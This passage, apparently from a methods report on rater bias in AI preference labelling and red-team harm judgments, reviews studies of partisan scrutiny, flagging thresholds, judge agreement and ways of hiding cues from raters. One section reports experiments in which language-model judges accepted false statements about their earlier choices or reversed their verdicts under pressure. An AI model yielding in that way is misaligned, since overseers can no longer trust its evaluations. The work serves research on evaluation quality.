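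*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a similar model for ordinary ratings, with separate terms for each annotator and each dialogue. A test for unequal checking should also let $b$ vary across raters. Otherwise, a few very partisan raters who judge many pairs can make the result look more certain than it is.

The model can separate the difficulty of an error from the effect of disagreement only if people on both sides have judged the same errors. If every rater supports gun control, every error in an anti-control answer is in an answer the raters disagree with. The project would then need outside raters, either opponents of gun control or people with no opinion, to establish how hard the errors are to find.

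Accuracy by belief group can't replace this comparison, because a group can score well overall and still miss most of the errors on its own side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports how accurately people with different initial beliefs judged claims about COVID-19, which is useful for comparing methods.

### A worked example with gun-control statements

Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, measured a related bias while working on a method for combining labels. They asked 110 American crowdworkers whether each of 12 statements about gun control was factual or an opinion, regardless of whether it was accurate or whether they agreed with it. These workers also placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Another 47 workers judged whether a liberal or a conservative would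 be more likely to use each statement in a debate.

Gemalmaz and Yin expected people to call a statement factual more readily if it suited their politics. They calculated four error rates for each worker. Let $F_L$ and $F_C$ be the shares of liberal and conservative factual statements that the worker called opinions, and $O_L$ and $O_C$ the shares of liberal and conservative opinions that the worker called factual. The bias score is

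$$\text{bias} = z(F_C) + z(O_L) - z(F_L) - z(O_C)$$

where $z$ subtracts the average over all workers and divides by the standard deviation. A high score means that the worker's mistakes favour liberal statements.

As expected, liberal workers had a higher average score (0.18) than conservative workers (−0.12), but neutral workers had the lowest (−0.47). The correlation between conservatism and the score was −0.086, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.374). This doesn't rule out a modest bias, because with 110 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.10, and a test has 80% power only for correlations of about 0.26 or stronger.

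The score also only compares workers with each other. Its average over all workers is zero by construction, so it can't show that a whole pool leans one way. Each of the four rates is based on only three statements on average, so individual scores are noisy.

The researchers then repeated the analysis on the statements that workers had most often got wrong:

| Statements included | Correlation | p-value | Below the usual 0.05 threshold? |
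|---|---|---|---|
| The hardest one | −0.192 | 0.044 | Yes |
| The two hardest | −0.243 | 0.011 | Yes |
| The three hardest | −0.255 | 0.007 | Yes |
| The four hardest | −0.182 | 0.057 | No |
| The five hardest | −0.221 | 0.021 | Yes |

Opinions plausibly matter more when the right answer is unclear, and Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that workers may be most biased on difficult tasks. But they identified the hardest statements from the same answers they tested for bias. Choosing statements by their overall error rate gives researchers several chances to find a correlation with politics, though it doesn't automatically create one, since mistakes by either side make a statement look hard. There are six tests, including the analysis of all 12 statements, and a simple correction for that number lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which only the result for the three hardest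 statements meets.

Each set of statements in the table contains the previous one, so the five results aren't five separate confirmations either. A single statement belongs to only one of the four categories, so a score based on one statement uses only one error rate. If that statement is a liberal opinion, a worker who calls everything factual appears to favour liberals. The full score was designed to cancel out such habits.

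The correct answers are also debatable. The researchers classed "Gun bans alleviate intimate partner homicide" as factual and "Easy usage of the guns increases firearm related deaths" as an opinion. Both seem to be causal claims that research could support or refute. A worker who marks the second as factual may understand the task differently rather than have a political bias.

The results for the hard statements are therefore a good reason to run another test, but weak evidence of bias by themselves. A labelling project could avoid this problem by having other people rank the items by difficulty and deciding before the test which items to analyse.

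### When a pattern fails to repeat

In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns in existing data before testing them on new data. They started with judgments by 200 American crowdworkers on 180 political statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated. Workers generally thought statements were truer than they were, and there was a slight trend, especially among Republicans, to overestimate statements from their own side more. As a result, the average worker judged the other parties' statements more accurately, as asymmetric scrutiny would predict.

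The researchers then wrote down seven hypotheses and their planned analyses before collecting new data, a practice called preregistration. In the new study, 302 workers completed the task and again overestimated truthfulness, by 0.33 on a scale where the largest possible error was 2. They overestimated it more when they liked the speaker (a correlation of 0.25). But the study found no significant evidence that the error depended on whether the worker's party matched the statement's (p = 0.112).

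Draws and colleagues say that this last result allows no conclusion either way. They used party as a stand-in for supporting a statement's goal, but a third of the political statements each worker judged came from Australian politics, where the American workers had no party. The result for liking the speaker doesn't settle the question either, because people can like a politician and disagree with a particular claim.

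Of the 2,742 people who began the task, 75% gave up, nearly all of them when they reached the first statement. The dropout rate was 18% higher than in the earlier study, which had two fewer questionnaires, and the researchers suspect the extra effort was the reason. A long opinion survey at the start of a labelling session could likewise leave a project with an unusual group of raters.

### A checklist for the design

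*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts a checklist for business decisions into 12 questions to ask before collecting labels. The question on confirmation bias is whether workers' preconceptions about the items could influence them too much. Six others cover liking for an item, other people's visible judgments, eye-catching but irrelevant details, stereotypes, early items that become a reference point, and irrelevant information that affects the whole judgment. The remaining five cover self-interest, overconfidence, unclear task length, unexpected consequences of taking part, and fear of not being paid.

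The checklist only identifies biases that might occur. To find out whether one does, the researchers recommend setting a threshold before collecting data, using more than one measure, and reading some cases that score high and some that score low. They also warn that a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no bias.

They tried this on a task in which crowdworkers judged what position a search result took on questions such as whether zoos should exist. In a pilot with 109 workers, the workers' own opinions correlated with the positions they attributed to the results (0.27, p = 0.002). The researchers suspected that ambiguous results were the cause, such as a page that only asked whether zoos were good or bad. They removed these results and recruited workers with better records. In the new data, from 56 workers, the correlation was −0.07 and no longer significant.

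Because the items and the workers changed together, nobody can tell which change helped. The evidence that the bias had gone was also weak, since the data fitted the hypothesis of no bias only 2.3 times as well as the alternative. Still, the comparison suggests that a test using only clear-cut planted errors may find no bias in raters who show plenty of it on the ambiguous answers in their normal work.

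### Differences that don't come from checking

Raters can spend longer on an answer they disagree with because it confuses them. Someone who has never read the case against gun control may need time to follow it, and may finish without checking anything. Extra time is better evidence of checking if the rater also looked up more claims or found more errors. A short comprehension question after some pairs can help identify confusion.

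A rater may also find an error without looking for it. Supporters of gun control, for example, might already know the correct figure for a statistic that opponents often misquote, and spot the mistake immediately. This still makes the labels uneven, but telling raters to check both answers equally would do less to fix it. If the gap appears for planted errors in facts that one side is more likely to know, but not for planted errors in arithmetic, knowledge is a likely explanation. If it appears for arithmetic too, unequal checking is more likely.

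Some pairs differ only on a question of values, such as whether the deaths a gun law would prevent justify restricting gun owners. An auditor can use these pairs to measure how often raters choose the side they agree with, but should leave them out of the detection rates because they contain no error to find.

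## Labelling harm and failure in red-team tests

In red-team testing, people try to make an AI system misbehave, and someone then judges whether they succeeded. The judge has to decide whether a single output is bad enough to count as harmful or as a failure, whereas a rater comparing two answers only has to say which is better. The judge is often the person who wrote the attack, as in other author-coupled labelling. The judge may also have nothing to look up, since a demeaning remark about a religious group, for example, may not make any factual claim.

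Asymmetric scrutiny in the strict sense can affect only outputs that someone could check, such as false medical advice or an invented news story. For other outputs, a rater's opinion is more likely to change how bad an output must be before the rater calls it harmful.

Researchers often don't define what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most papers used software to judge the outputs, and 13 used human judges.

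Wan and colleagues point out that a judge could be deciding either whether the model did what the attacker asked or whether its output could cause harm. In their guideline for labelling 1,040 outputs, they weighed these questions differently depending on the subject. For weapons or hacking, an output that gave steps counted as a failure even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, an output counted as a failure only if it could plausibly do harm, so an obviously absurd story did not count.

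Even with a written guideline, a rater needs to know something about the subject. A rater who can program can tell whether code would run but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. One who already believes a false political story could fail to label it as misinformation.

### Where opinions can enter

A tester's opinions can affect the results before anyone judges an output, because testers may look mainly for the failures they expect. Suppose a model insults conservatives and liberals at the same rate, in 10% of attempts to get an insult. Testers who expect it to be unfair to conservatives make 80 attempts to get insults about conservatives and 20 to get insults about liberals. They record eight insults about conservatives and two about liberals.

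Reporting failure rates as well as counts would correct this example, unless testers also try harder at attacks they expect to work. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind project (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), software assigned each tester a rule to make the model break, rather than leaving the choice to them. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also picked the group to target at random.

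Raters may also be quicker to call an output harmful when they dislike what it says. Suppose an assistant writes that a party's voters are too frightened to think for themselves. A supporter of the party sees a demeaning generalisation about a group, while an opponent sees an exaggerated political opinion. Both have read the sentence equally carefully, and there is no fact to check. A rater whose verdict changes when the party's name changes is applying two thresholds for harm.

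Testers who grade their own attacks may read harm into an ambiguous reply because they have spent time trying to produce a failure. They could also err in the other direction, because a tester who wanted something worse may record an attempt as unsuccessful even though an outsider would find the reply offensive.

### The same insult aimed at two parties

Experiments with social media comments, rather than AI outputs, show how much the target of an insult can affect whether people flag it. In *Social bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025) asked 316 Americans to flag any comments they found offensive and would normally report. Everyone read the same 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical comments, except that the party named was the participant's own for some and the opposing one for others.

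| Who judged | Abuse of own party flagged | Abuse of other party flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 54.9% | 41.8% |
| Democrats | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Everyone | 50.5% | 43.8% |

Participants also flagged more of the mild criticism when it named their own party (2%) than when it did not (0.5%). Flagging more of both kinds suggests that they had a lower threshold for flagging rather than that they read more closely.

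A majority vote can widen such a gap. If every abusive comment were equally likely to be flagged and raters decided independently, a panel of three Republicans would flag 57% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 38% of the abuse aimed at Democrats, widening the gap from 13 points to 19. A balanced pool would still have a gap, with 50% of raters flagging abuse of Republicans and 44% flagging abuse of Democrats, because only the Republicans in this experiment clearly favoured their own side.

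Enock and colleagues also found that people protected their own side in experiments on vaccination, climate change and abortion. But which party's members do this can depend on the task. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans false headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found the claims false. Democrats were 13 percentage points less likely to report a headline as harmful when it suited their party, while Republicans were equally likely to report a headline whichever party it suited. Labelling teams therefore can't assume they know which party's raters will be biased.

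Researchers who studied more than a hundred Reddit communities also found political bias in moderators' actual decisions to remove comments (University of Michigan, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*).

### How often judges agree

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early Anthropic project that collected 38,961 attacks from 324 American crowdworkers. After each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used some of these choices to train a reward model that scored harmlessness, so the workers' judgments affected later models as well as the test results. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective.

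Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 attacks on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Among the attack's author and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the author. If raters called 35% of attacks successful, about as often as the attacks' authors did, two raters would agree 54.5% of the time by chance. Kappas of 0.49 and 0.55 would then mean they actually agreed about 77% and 80% of the time.

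Authors may therefore have judged their own attacks differently than everyone else did, but it's unclear from these figures whether they were more generous or harsher. The reviewers also shared a chat channel for discussing examples, which might have made their judgments more similar.

Low agreement can reflect how raters label refusals rather than disagreement about harm. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, of 0.82 for judgments of GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude gave more standard refusals, and in over half of the disagreements about its outputs, one rater coded the output as a refusal while another rated it "not at all harmful".

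In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied disagreement among raters. They had 123 Americans judge the same 350 adversarial conversations and kept the ratings of 104, after excluding people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The majority verdict differed from a safety expert's in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. The experts may have noticed more, but they also wrote the guidelines for safety raters, so they may have had stricter standards than the public.

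Aroyo and colleagues recorded each rater's gender, ethnicity and age group, and how long the rater spent on each conversation. They didn't record political opinions, so their data can't show whether raters spend longer on outputs they disagree with. They acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error.

### When disagreement carries information

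Weidinger and colleagues treated personal experience as a form of expertise. They collected 8,360 dialogues and usually gave attacks on a demographic group to annotators from that group, but gave some to outsiders for comparison. Group members judged that the model had broken a rule in 45% of cases. The paper gives the outsiders' figure as 39% in one place and 30% in another, but its separate outsider figures for hate speech and stereotypes are both 41%, so the gap is probably closer to 5 points than to 15. The gap was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes.

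Enock and colleagues found much the same pattern, that people flagged more when the target was their own group, and called it bias. Both interpretations can be right because the two studies used different material. In Enock and colleagues' study, the comments about parties were explicitly abusive and only the party's name changed, so party members had no hidden meaning to recognise. In the Google DeepMind project, group members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, which an outsider might miss.

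An auditor can distinguish experience from an unequal threshold by asking the rater which words are harmful and why, then showing the explanation to an outsider. If the outsider recognises the reference, the rater had useful information. The auditor can also show the rater an equivalent remark about another group. If the rater accepts it, the threshold is probably unequal. Some remarks are worse about one group than another because of its history, so the auditor has to choose the equivalents carefully.

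People don't always judge attacks on their own group more strictly than outsiders do. According to *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave content about Asian people lower toxicity ratings than Asian raters did. But they gave content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women higher ratings than members of those groups did.

Some disagreements come from values. Appel and colleagues found that, even among people who agreed a headline was false, Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to report it as harmful. This difference appeared whichever party the headline favoured, so it isn't a sign that raters scrutinised one party's headlines more. Beliefs about facts also mattered. Participants rated 20% of the headlines as accurate despite a warning that they were false, and were more likely to do so when a headline suited their party. Asking separately whether an output is true and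 whether it is harmful lets an auditor see whether raters disagree about facts or values.

Studies of AI that record raters' politics have found modest effects. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, some of which came from Anthropic's red-team data. Political orientation had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, but conservatives rated the answers as more sensitive and emotionally aware than liberals did. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. Liberals gave slightly lower ratings, but raters' traits, including politics, explained only 2.3% of the variation when the researchers considered each trait separately.

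These averages could hide unequal thresholds. If liberals are stricter about insults to liberals, and conservatives about insults to conservatives, the two groups can have the same average. Ali and colleagues estimated one overall effect of raters' politics. Li and colleagues also tested whether the effect varied by type of harm, but not whether it varied by which side a request favoured.

People may disagree less when the harm is obvious. *Democrats and Republicans may agree more on hate speech than you think* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which Democrats wanted more censorship than Republicans, but both largely agreed on which types of hate speech to restrict.

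### What the 18.6% figure measures

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts on the 150 requests in PluriHarms. Their other dataset, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot replies and also shows raters contradicting themselves. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

They used two definitions of inconsistency. When comparing similar prompts, they called a rater inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. For the flipped verdicts, they sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

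$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores requests on the same theme alike. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio and simulated panels of five, which decided by majority vote whether each request scored above 50. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from the whole pool on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11.

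The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, or 28 of 150 verdicts. Removing the less consistent raters flips only 17 verdicts, or 11%. Similarly, the 13.2-point shift in ratings is the difference between the two halves, so if they are equal in size, removing one moves the pool's average by about 6.6 points.

A high ratio can result from careful rating. The requests range from harmless to clearly dangerous, so a rater who separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme can look less consistent than one who gives every request about drugs the same high score.

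The result provides little evidence about how raters' beliefs affect their judgments, because the raters judged requests, which usually have no conclusion to agree or disagree with, and political affiliation didn't predict the ratio. The simulation does show that verdicts from small panels can depend on which raters a project keeps.

### Strain as a rival explanation

Harm labels could also shift because the work is distressing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress changes what raters notice, tolerate and reward. They suggest that if the same people do safety labelling and preference comparisons, strain from one task could affect their judgments in the other. They describe how to test this hypothesis, but there are no measurements yet.

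Stress should change a rater's verdicts as the strain builds up, whichever party an output insults, while belief should make verdicts depend on which party is named, even at the start of the first shift. A project could look for both effects by giving raters mirrored items early and late in their work. The little evidence from Anthropic's project doesn't point to severe strain. Reviewers who answered an optional survey generally reported few negative emotions, though those who found the work hardest may not have answered.

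### Changing how a project judges attacks

Having each attack judged by someone who didn't write it removes the problem of self-grading. Weidinger and colleagues asked testers for a preliminary verdict and then had other people judge the dialogue. The best evidence that this helps comes from Ganguli and colleagues, who found that agreement between raters rose from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.55 when they left out the person who wrote the attack. That rise is small and may have other causes. A project can measure the effect on its own data by comparing the tester's verdict with the independent one. A separate judge may still share the tester's politics, and hiding the source of the output requires a separate step.

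Judges should also name the rule an output breaks and write down their reason. In the Google DeepMind project, these explanations showed that some annotators interpreted the rules differently. They disagreed, for instance, about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke a rule and whether the attacker was to blame for tricking the model. A project can settle such questions by rewriting the rule. Written reasons also let an auditor see whether a judge excuses insults to one party as "only an opinion" but not similar insults to the other.

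The evidence that written reasons improve agreement is weaker. Krippendorff's alpha in that project was still only 0.50, and no comparison group judged without giving reasons. Explanations can also be hard to interpret. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected raters' comments on AI-generated images to learn why they made their decisions, but raters may come up with a reason only after deciding.

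In the Google DeepMind project, two annotators rated each dialogue on a four-point scale. If their ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a new verdict. The researchers kept all three judgements. These arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side, but the researchers didn't measure whether the arbitrators' verdicts were more accurate.

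This system can't catch a mistake that both annotators make. At the flagging rates in the experiment on party insults, two Republicans judging independently would both let an abusive comment pass 34% of the time if it targeted Democrats and 20% of the time if it targeted Republicans. No arbitrator would see those comments, so a project should also send a random sample of undisputed items for another judgment.

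## Hiding cues that reveal which side an answer is on

A judge who didn't write an attack can still see which party the output insults, and perhaps which model produced it. Blinding means hiding such information so that raters can't use it to decide which answers to check closely. A project can hide at least six things, but hiding each has a drawback, because the same information sometimes helps a rater judge the answer.

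| What to hide | How to hide it | What raters lose |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Remove names and logos, cut sentences in which the model names itself, and randomise the order of the answers | The chance to catch a model's false statements about itself |
| The identity and opinion of the user, or of a quoted speaker | Write "a politician" instead of the name, or reword the prompt as a neutral question | Context that can decide what a statement means or whether an answer flatters the user |
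| Party and ideology words | Replace them all with the same placeholder | Facts about parties, and the sense of some sentences |
| Other people's verdicts | Collect every label before showing any, and block web pages that publish the verdict | A warning that they may have misread something |
| The rater's own earlier choice | Show the whole pair again, in a new order and without the old label | Time, since they have to judge from scratch |
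| The conclusion, while they check the evidence | Show them separate claims taken from the answers | The argument that connects the claims |

The user's opinion is the hardest of these to hide. If a prompt begins "As a gun owner, I know these laws never work", a project can reword it for raters as "Do these laws work?" But an answer that begins "You're right" makes no sense next to the reworded prompt. The project would have to edit the answers too, and raters would then be judging text the assistant didn't write. They also couldn't recognise sycophancy without knowing what the user believes. When raters label answers to prompts they wrote themselves, rewording works only if the project gives the pair to someone else.

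### Party labels and speakers' names

In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) tested how seeing a party's name affects the way people classify texts. They gave ten coders 200 statements each about immigration, taken from election manifestos. They attached party names at random and left some statements without one, so differences in coding between party names couldn't come from the statements themselves.

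Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration when it carried the name of the Greens, and less likely to call a statement anti-immigration when it carried the name of a populist radical-right party. The names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. The radical-right result, as worded in the abstract, is the opposite of what such a party's reputation would suggest. Perhaps coders expected harsh language from the radical right, so an ordinary statement seemed mild by comparison.

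The results also suggest that coders used party names as a shortcut when a statement was ambiguous. Hiding names should therefore matter most for vague answers, but it may also remove the most useful information from them. A promise to manage immigration fairly can mean different things from different parties, so a coder who uses the name isn't necessarily making a mistake.

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) cites two other studies, from 2000 and 2016, in which party cues affected human coders, so the evidence that labels can change a judgment is fairly good. But Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer tested what coders believed about the parties' positions, not whether coders were more lenient toward a party they supported.

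La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2020), in *Crowdsourcing truthfulness*, found that crowdworkers checking facts tended to trust content that matched their beliefs, even when experts had marked it as false. According to a later summary by La Barbera, Soprano and colleagues (2023), *Fact-Checking at Scale with Crowdsourcing*, ten American workers judged each of 120 statements by US politicians and were more lenient towards politicians from their own party. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect. The researchers varied the rating scale, not whether workers knew who the speaker was, so workers may have been reacting to the statement rather than the speaker, in which case hiding the speaker's name wouldn't help.

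For a rough comparison, a follow-up by Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, collected 5,400 judgments of 120 American and 60 Australian political statements, always showing the speaker's name. All the workers were American, so the Australian politicians' names probably told them little. Workers who opposed a wall on the Mexican border were better than its supporters at telling true statements from false ones. The researchers report this difference for the American statements and for all statements together, but not for the Australian ones alone. Familiar names may encourage partisan judgments, but familiar topics could also explain this pattern, and each worker judged only three Australian statements, which makes a difference harder to detect.

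A speaker's party may have only a small effect on how much people believe a statement. *Would I lie to you?* reports two experiments in which people rated politicians' statements before and after a fact-check. They believed factual statements more when the politician was from their own party. In the first experiment, this effect had a partial eta squared of 0.02, meaning it explained about 2% of the variation left after accounting for the other effects, compared with 0.60 for the fact-check. If raters behave similarly, reliably checking each claim would improve their labels far more than hiding names would.

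Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that attributed equally strong arguments to either highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source didn't seem to affect participants' evaluations. They expect it to matter earlier, by influencing how much effort people put into understanding an argument. If they are right, seeing a source's name could still lead raters to scrutinize answers unequally when they have a long queue and can decide how closely to read.

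### Removing political words

A project can also remove the words that name an answer's side. Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, had seven language models write articles on economic headlines from a socialist, capitalist or neutral perspective. They replaced words such as "socialism" and "capitalism" with "BLANK" so readers would have to rely on tone, values and argument. Ten postgraduate researchers read the articles in sets of three and decided which was socialist, which capitalist and which neutral.

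They identified the intended perspective for 75% of the 500 articles, when guessing would have given 33%. The figure ranged from 63% for articles by Gemma to 87% for articles by Phi. Kennedy and colleagues used masking to find out whether the models had written from the perspective they were given, not to reduce bias in the readers. They didn't show anyone the unmasked articles for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether masking helped. It does show how much of an article's politics can remain visible without the obvious words. (The readers were looking for a perspective, though, and raters who are thinking about accuracy might notice less.)

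A project that masks words should decide in advance which ones to mask and treat both sides alike. It should leave a word in place when a factual claim depends on it, such as "Democratic" in "the Democratic governor signed the law". Masking can also hide a fault, since raters can't mark an answer down for calling one party's voters extremists if they can't see the word.

The main limit of blinding is that an answer's conclusion usually reveals its side, even after names and party labels are removed. An answer about whether stricter gun laws reduce deaths has to say yes, no or something in between, and raters will agree or disagree with it whoever wrote it. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that people were more inclined to believe statements that matched their own politics, whether or not the statements were true.

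### Earlier choices and other people's verdicts

Raters may also defend an answer because they chose it before. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people judge their own arguments more strictly when they think someone else wrote them. In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. They then saw the same problems with an answer and a reason supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the supposed participant's answer and reason were their own, and the screen falsely told them they had originally answered differently.

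When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Among the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument. In a second experiment with 174 people, 46% said they had noticed, and 58% of the others had rejected their own argument. Participants rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers in the first experiment and 69% in the second, compared with 41% and 43% of their arguments for right answers. They had been much less critical when writing the arguments. In the second experiment, participants gave a quick answer and then had to justify it, and they changed only 17% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones while writing their justifications.

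These results support asymmetric scrutiny more directly than the ratings of political arguments that Deans-Browne and colleagues collected, in which disagreement lowered ratings without making people better at spotting contradictions. Logic problems have a right answer that a careful reader can work out, which may explain the difference. However, the trick made participants think both that someone else had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from that of disagreement. Some participants may also have just kept the answer the screen attributed to them, which counted as rejecting the argument.

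Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a similar trick with real preference comparisons. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's public hh-rlhf data. After half of the choices, a new page showed the answer they had chosen and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as their choice. Workers did not object in 91% of these 200 cases. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness."

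The 91% figure overstates how forgetful the workers were. In 34.5% of cases, the reason they gave fitted the answer they had chosen, in 21% it fitted the swapped one, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. The page showed only one answer, so workers couldn't compare it with the other, and some may have assumed that the website had made a mistake. Wu also didn't ask about opinions on the subjects of the answers. In an older experiment on moral attitudes that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes, so raters would probably notice more swaps on a subject like gun control. Because the swap came after the choice, Wu's experiment doesn't show that the workers' original labels were wrong.

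Both experiments are relevant to blind re-rating, in which a rater judges a pair again without seeing the earlier label. A project will learn little by showing raters their recorded choice and asking them to confirm it, because many of Wu's workers went along with a false record. Asking for a written reason doesn't solve this, because when workers missed a swap, they wrote reasons about as long as their genuine ones and spent about as long writing them. The project should have raters compare both answers again from scratch.

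Even then, blind re-rating removes only a rater's attachment to the earlier choice. The participants in the logic experiments may have become critical because they thought they held the opposite view. A rater whose opinion hasn't changed will probably give the same label again. A project could imitate the experiments by presenting raters' own written reasons as someone else's, but about half of the participants said they had noticed the trick. Raters who discover that their employer is deceiving them may also stop trusting its instructions.

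Model judges also need protection from earlier verdicts. Wu tested 15 language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since overtaken. When Wu calmly and falsely told them that they had chosen the other answer, nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases. But some relied on their earlier written reasoning to notice the mistake. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when it could see that reasoning and 51.7% of the time when it could see only its choice.

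Wu also described the model's choice correctly, then said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. A project that uses a model as a judge should start a new conversation for each judgment and leave out other people's opinions.

Human raters can also find other people's verdicts through a web search. In the study of 120 statements, more than 70% of the sources workers cited as evidence came from PolitiFact, the fact-checking organisation whose verdicts the researchers were using as the correct answers. For the follow-up, Roitero and colleagues built a search tool that left out websites containing those verdicts. A labelling project could use such a tool to log searches and to limit how freely raters can pick sources from their own side, as Taber and Lodge's participants did. Workers never went beyond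 the first page of results, so the quality of the search tool would largely determine what raters find. Blocking fact-checkers makes sense in a test of how well raters check claims, but in ordinary labelling it would remove some of the best evidence available to them.

### Checking claims before seeing the conclusion

To hide the conclusion, a project has to separate checking from grading. Registered reports in science do something similar, with referees assessing a study's methods before the results exist. *Understanding belief in political statements* is one example.

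Take a pair of answers about gun laws that contain two of the planted errors described earlier. One gives a fall in gun deaths from 400 to 300 a year as 33%, and the other dates Australia's National Firearms Agreement to 1998. The first stage could work as follows:

1. A person or a model copies out every number, date and named event from both answers. The project sets this rule in advance, because someone who dislikes an answer might otherwise extract more claims from it.
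2. The same person or model turns each claim into a question, such as "What is the percentage change from 400 to 300?" or "In what year did Australia adopt the National Firearms Agreement?"
3. Checkers answer the questions in random order, mixed with questions from other pairs, and record their sources.
4. Software or another person compares the checkers' results with the original claims and marks the errors, which here are the 33% (it should be 25%) and the 1998 (it should be 1996).

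In the second stage, a different rater reads both complete answers with the errors marked and chooses the better one.

Giving checkers questions instead of claims hides more, because the checker doesn't know what figure the answer gave. But a checker who has to find out how many people a state's gun law saved can probably still guess which side the question came from.

In the earlier example, the rater caught 30% of errors in agreeable answers and 60% in disagreeable ones, and the agreeable answer won 56% of comparisons. If checkers who can't tell which side a claim supports catch 45% of errors in both, the agreeable answer wins half the time. If checkers can guess the side of half the claims, and check those as unevenly as before, the detection gap falls from 30 points to 15 and the agreeable answer wins 53% of comparisons.

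Blinding evens out the accuracy of these labels between the two sides without raising the average. When only one answer contains an error, the correct answer now wins 72.5% of the time whichever side it is on, the average of the earlier 80% and 65%. Making checkers look up every claim could help more. If this lets them catch 80% of errors, the correct answer wins 90% of the time.

The rater's opinion can still affect the second stage. Suppose checkers catch 45% of errors on both sides, but when the two answers have equally many marked errors, the rater picks the agreeable one 55% of the time rather than 50%. The agreeable answer then wins 53.5% of comparisons. With the two-stage form, an auditor can see this happening because the project records the errors separately from the rater's choice.

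Some faults can't be seen in a list of separate claims. An answer can mislead by giving only the true facts that favour its side, as the agreeing chatbots did in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Its conclusion may also not follow from its evidence. The second rater has to see the conclusion to judge either fault, so the two-stage form mainly protects against uneven fact-checking.

The case for using this form on preference data is inferred from related work. Wu recommends methods that make raters state their criteria before they commit to a choice, but didn't test one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports that error-checking affected overall scores, which supports checking before grading. But those raters could see the whole answer while they checked, so the result isn't evidence for hiding the conclusion.

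A project could test the form by dividing its raters into three groups. The first would compare answers in the usual way, the second would check every extracted claim with the full answers visible, and the third would check the same claims with the answers hidden. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of making raters check every claim, and comparing the last two would show the effect of hiding the conclusion.

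The project should measure these differences with planted errors, not by how accurately a reward model predicts other labels. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels used to train a small reward model, its accuracy on a separate set of comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. If the separate labels come from raters who could see the conclusions, a reward model that has learned those raters' bias will even be more accurate than one trained on blinded labels.

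## Showing raters the opposing case

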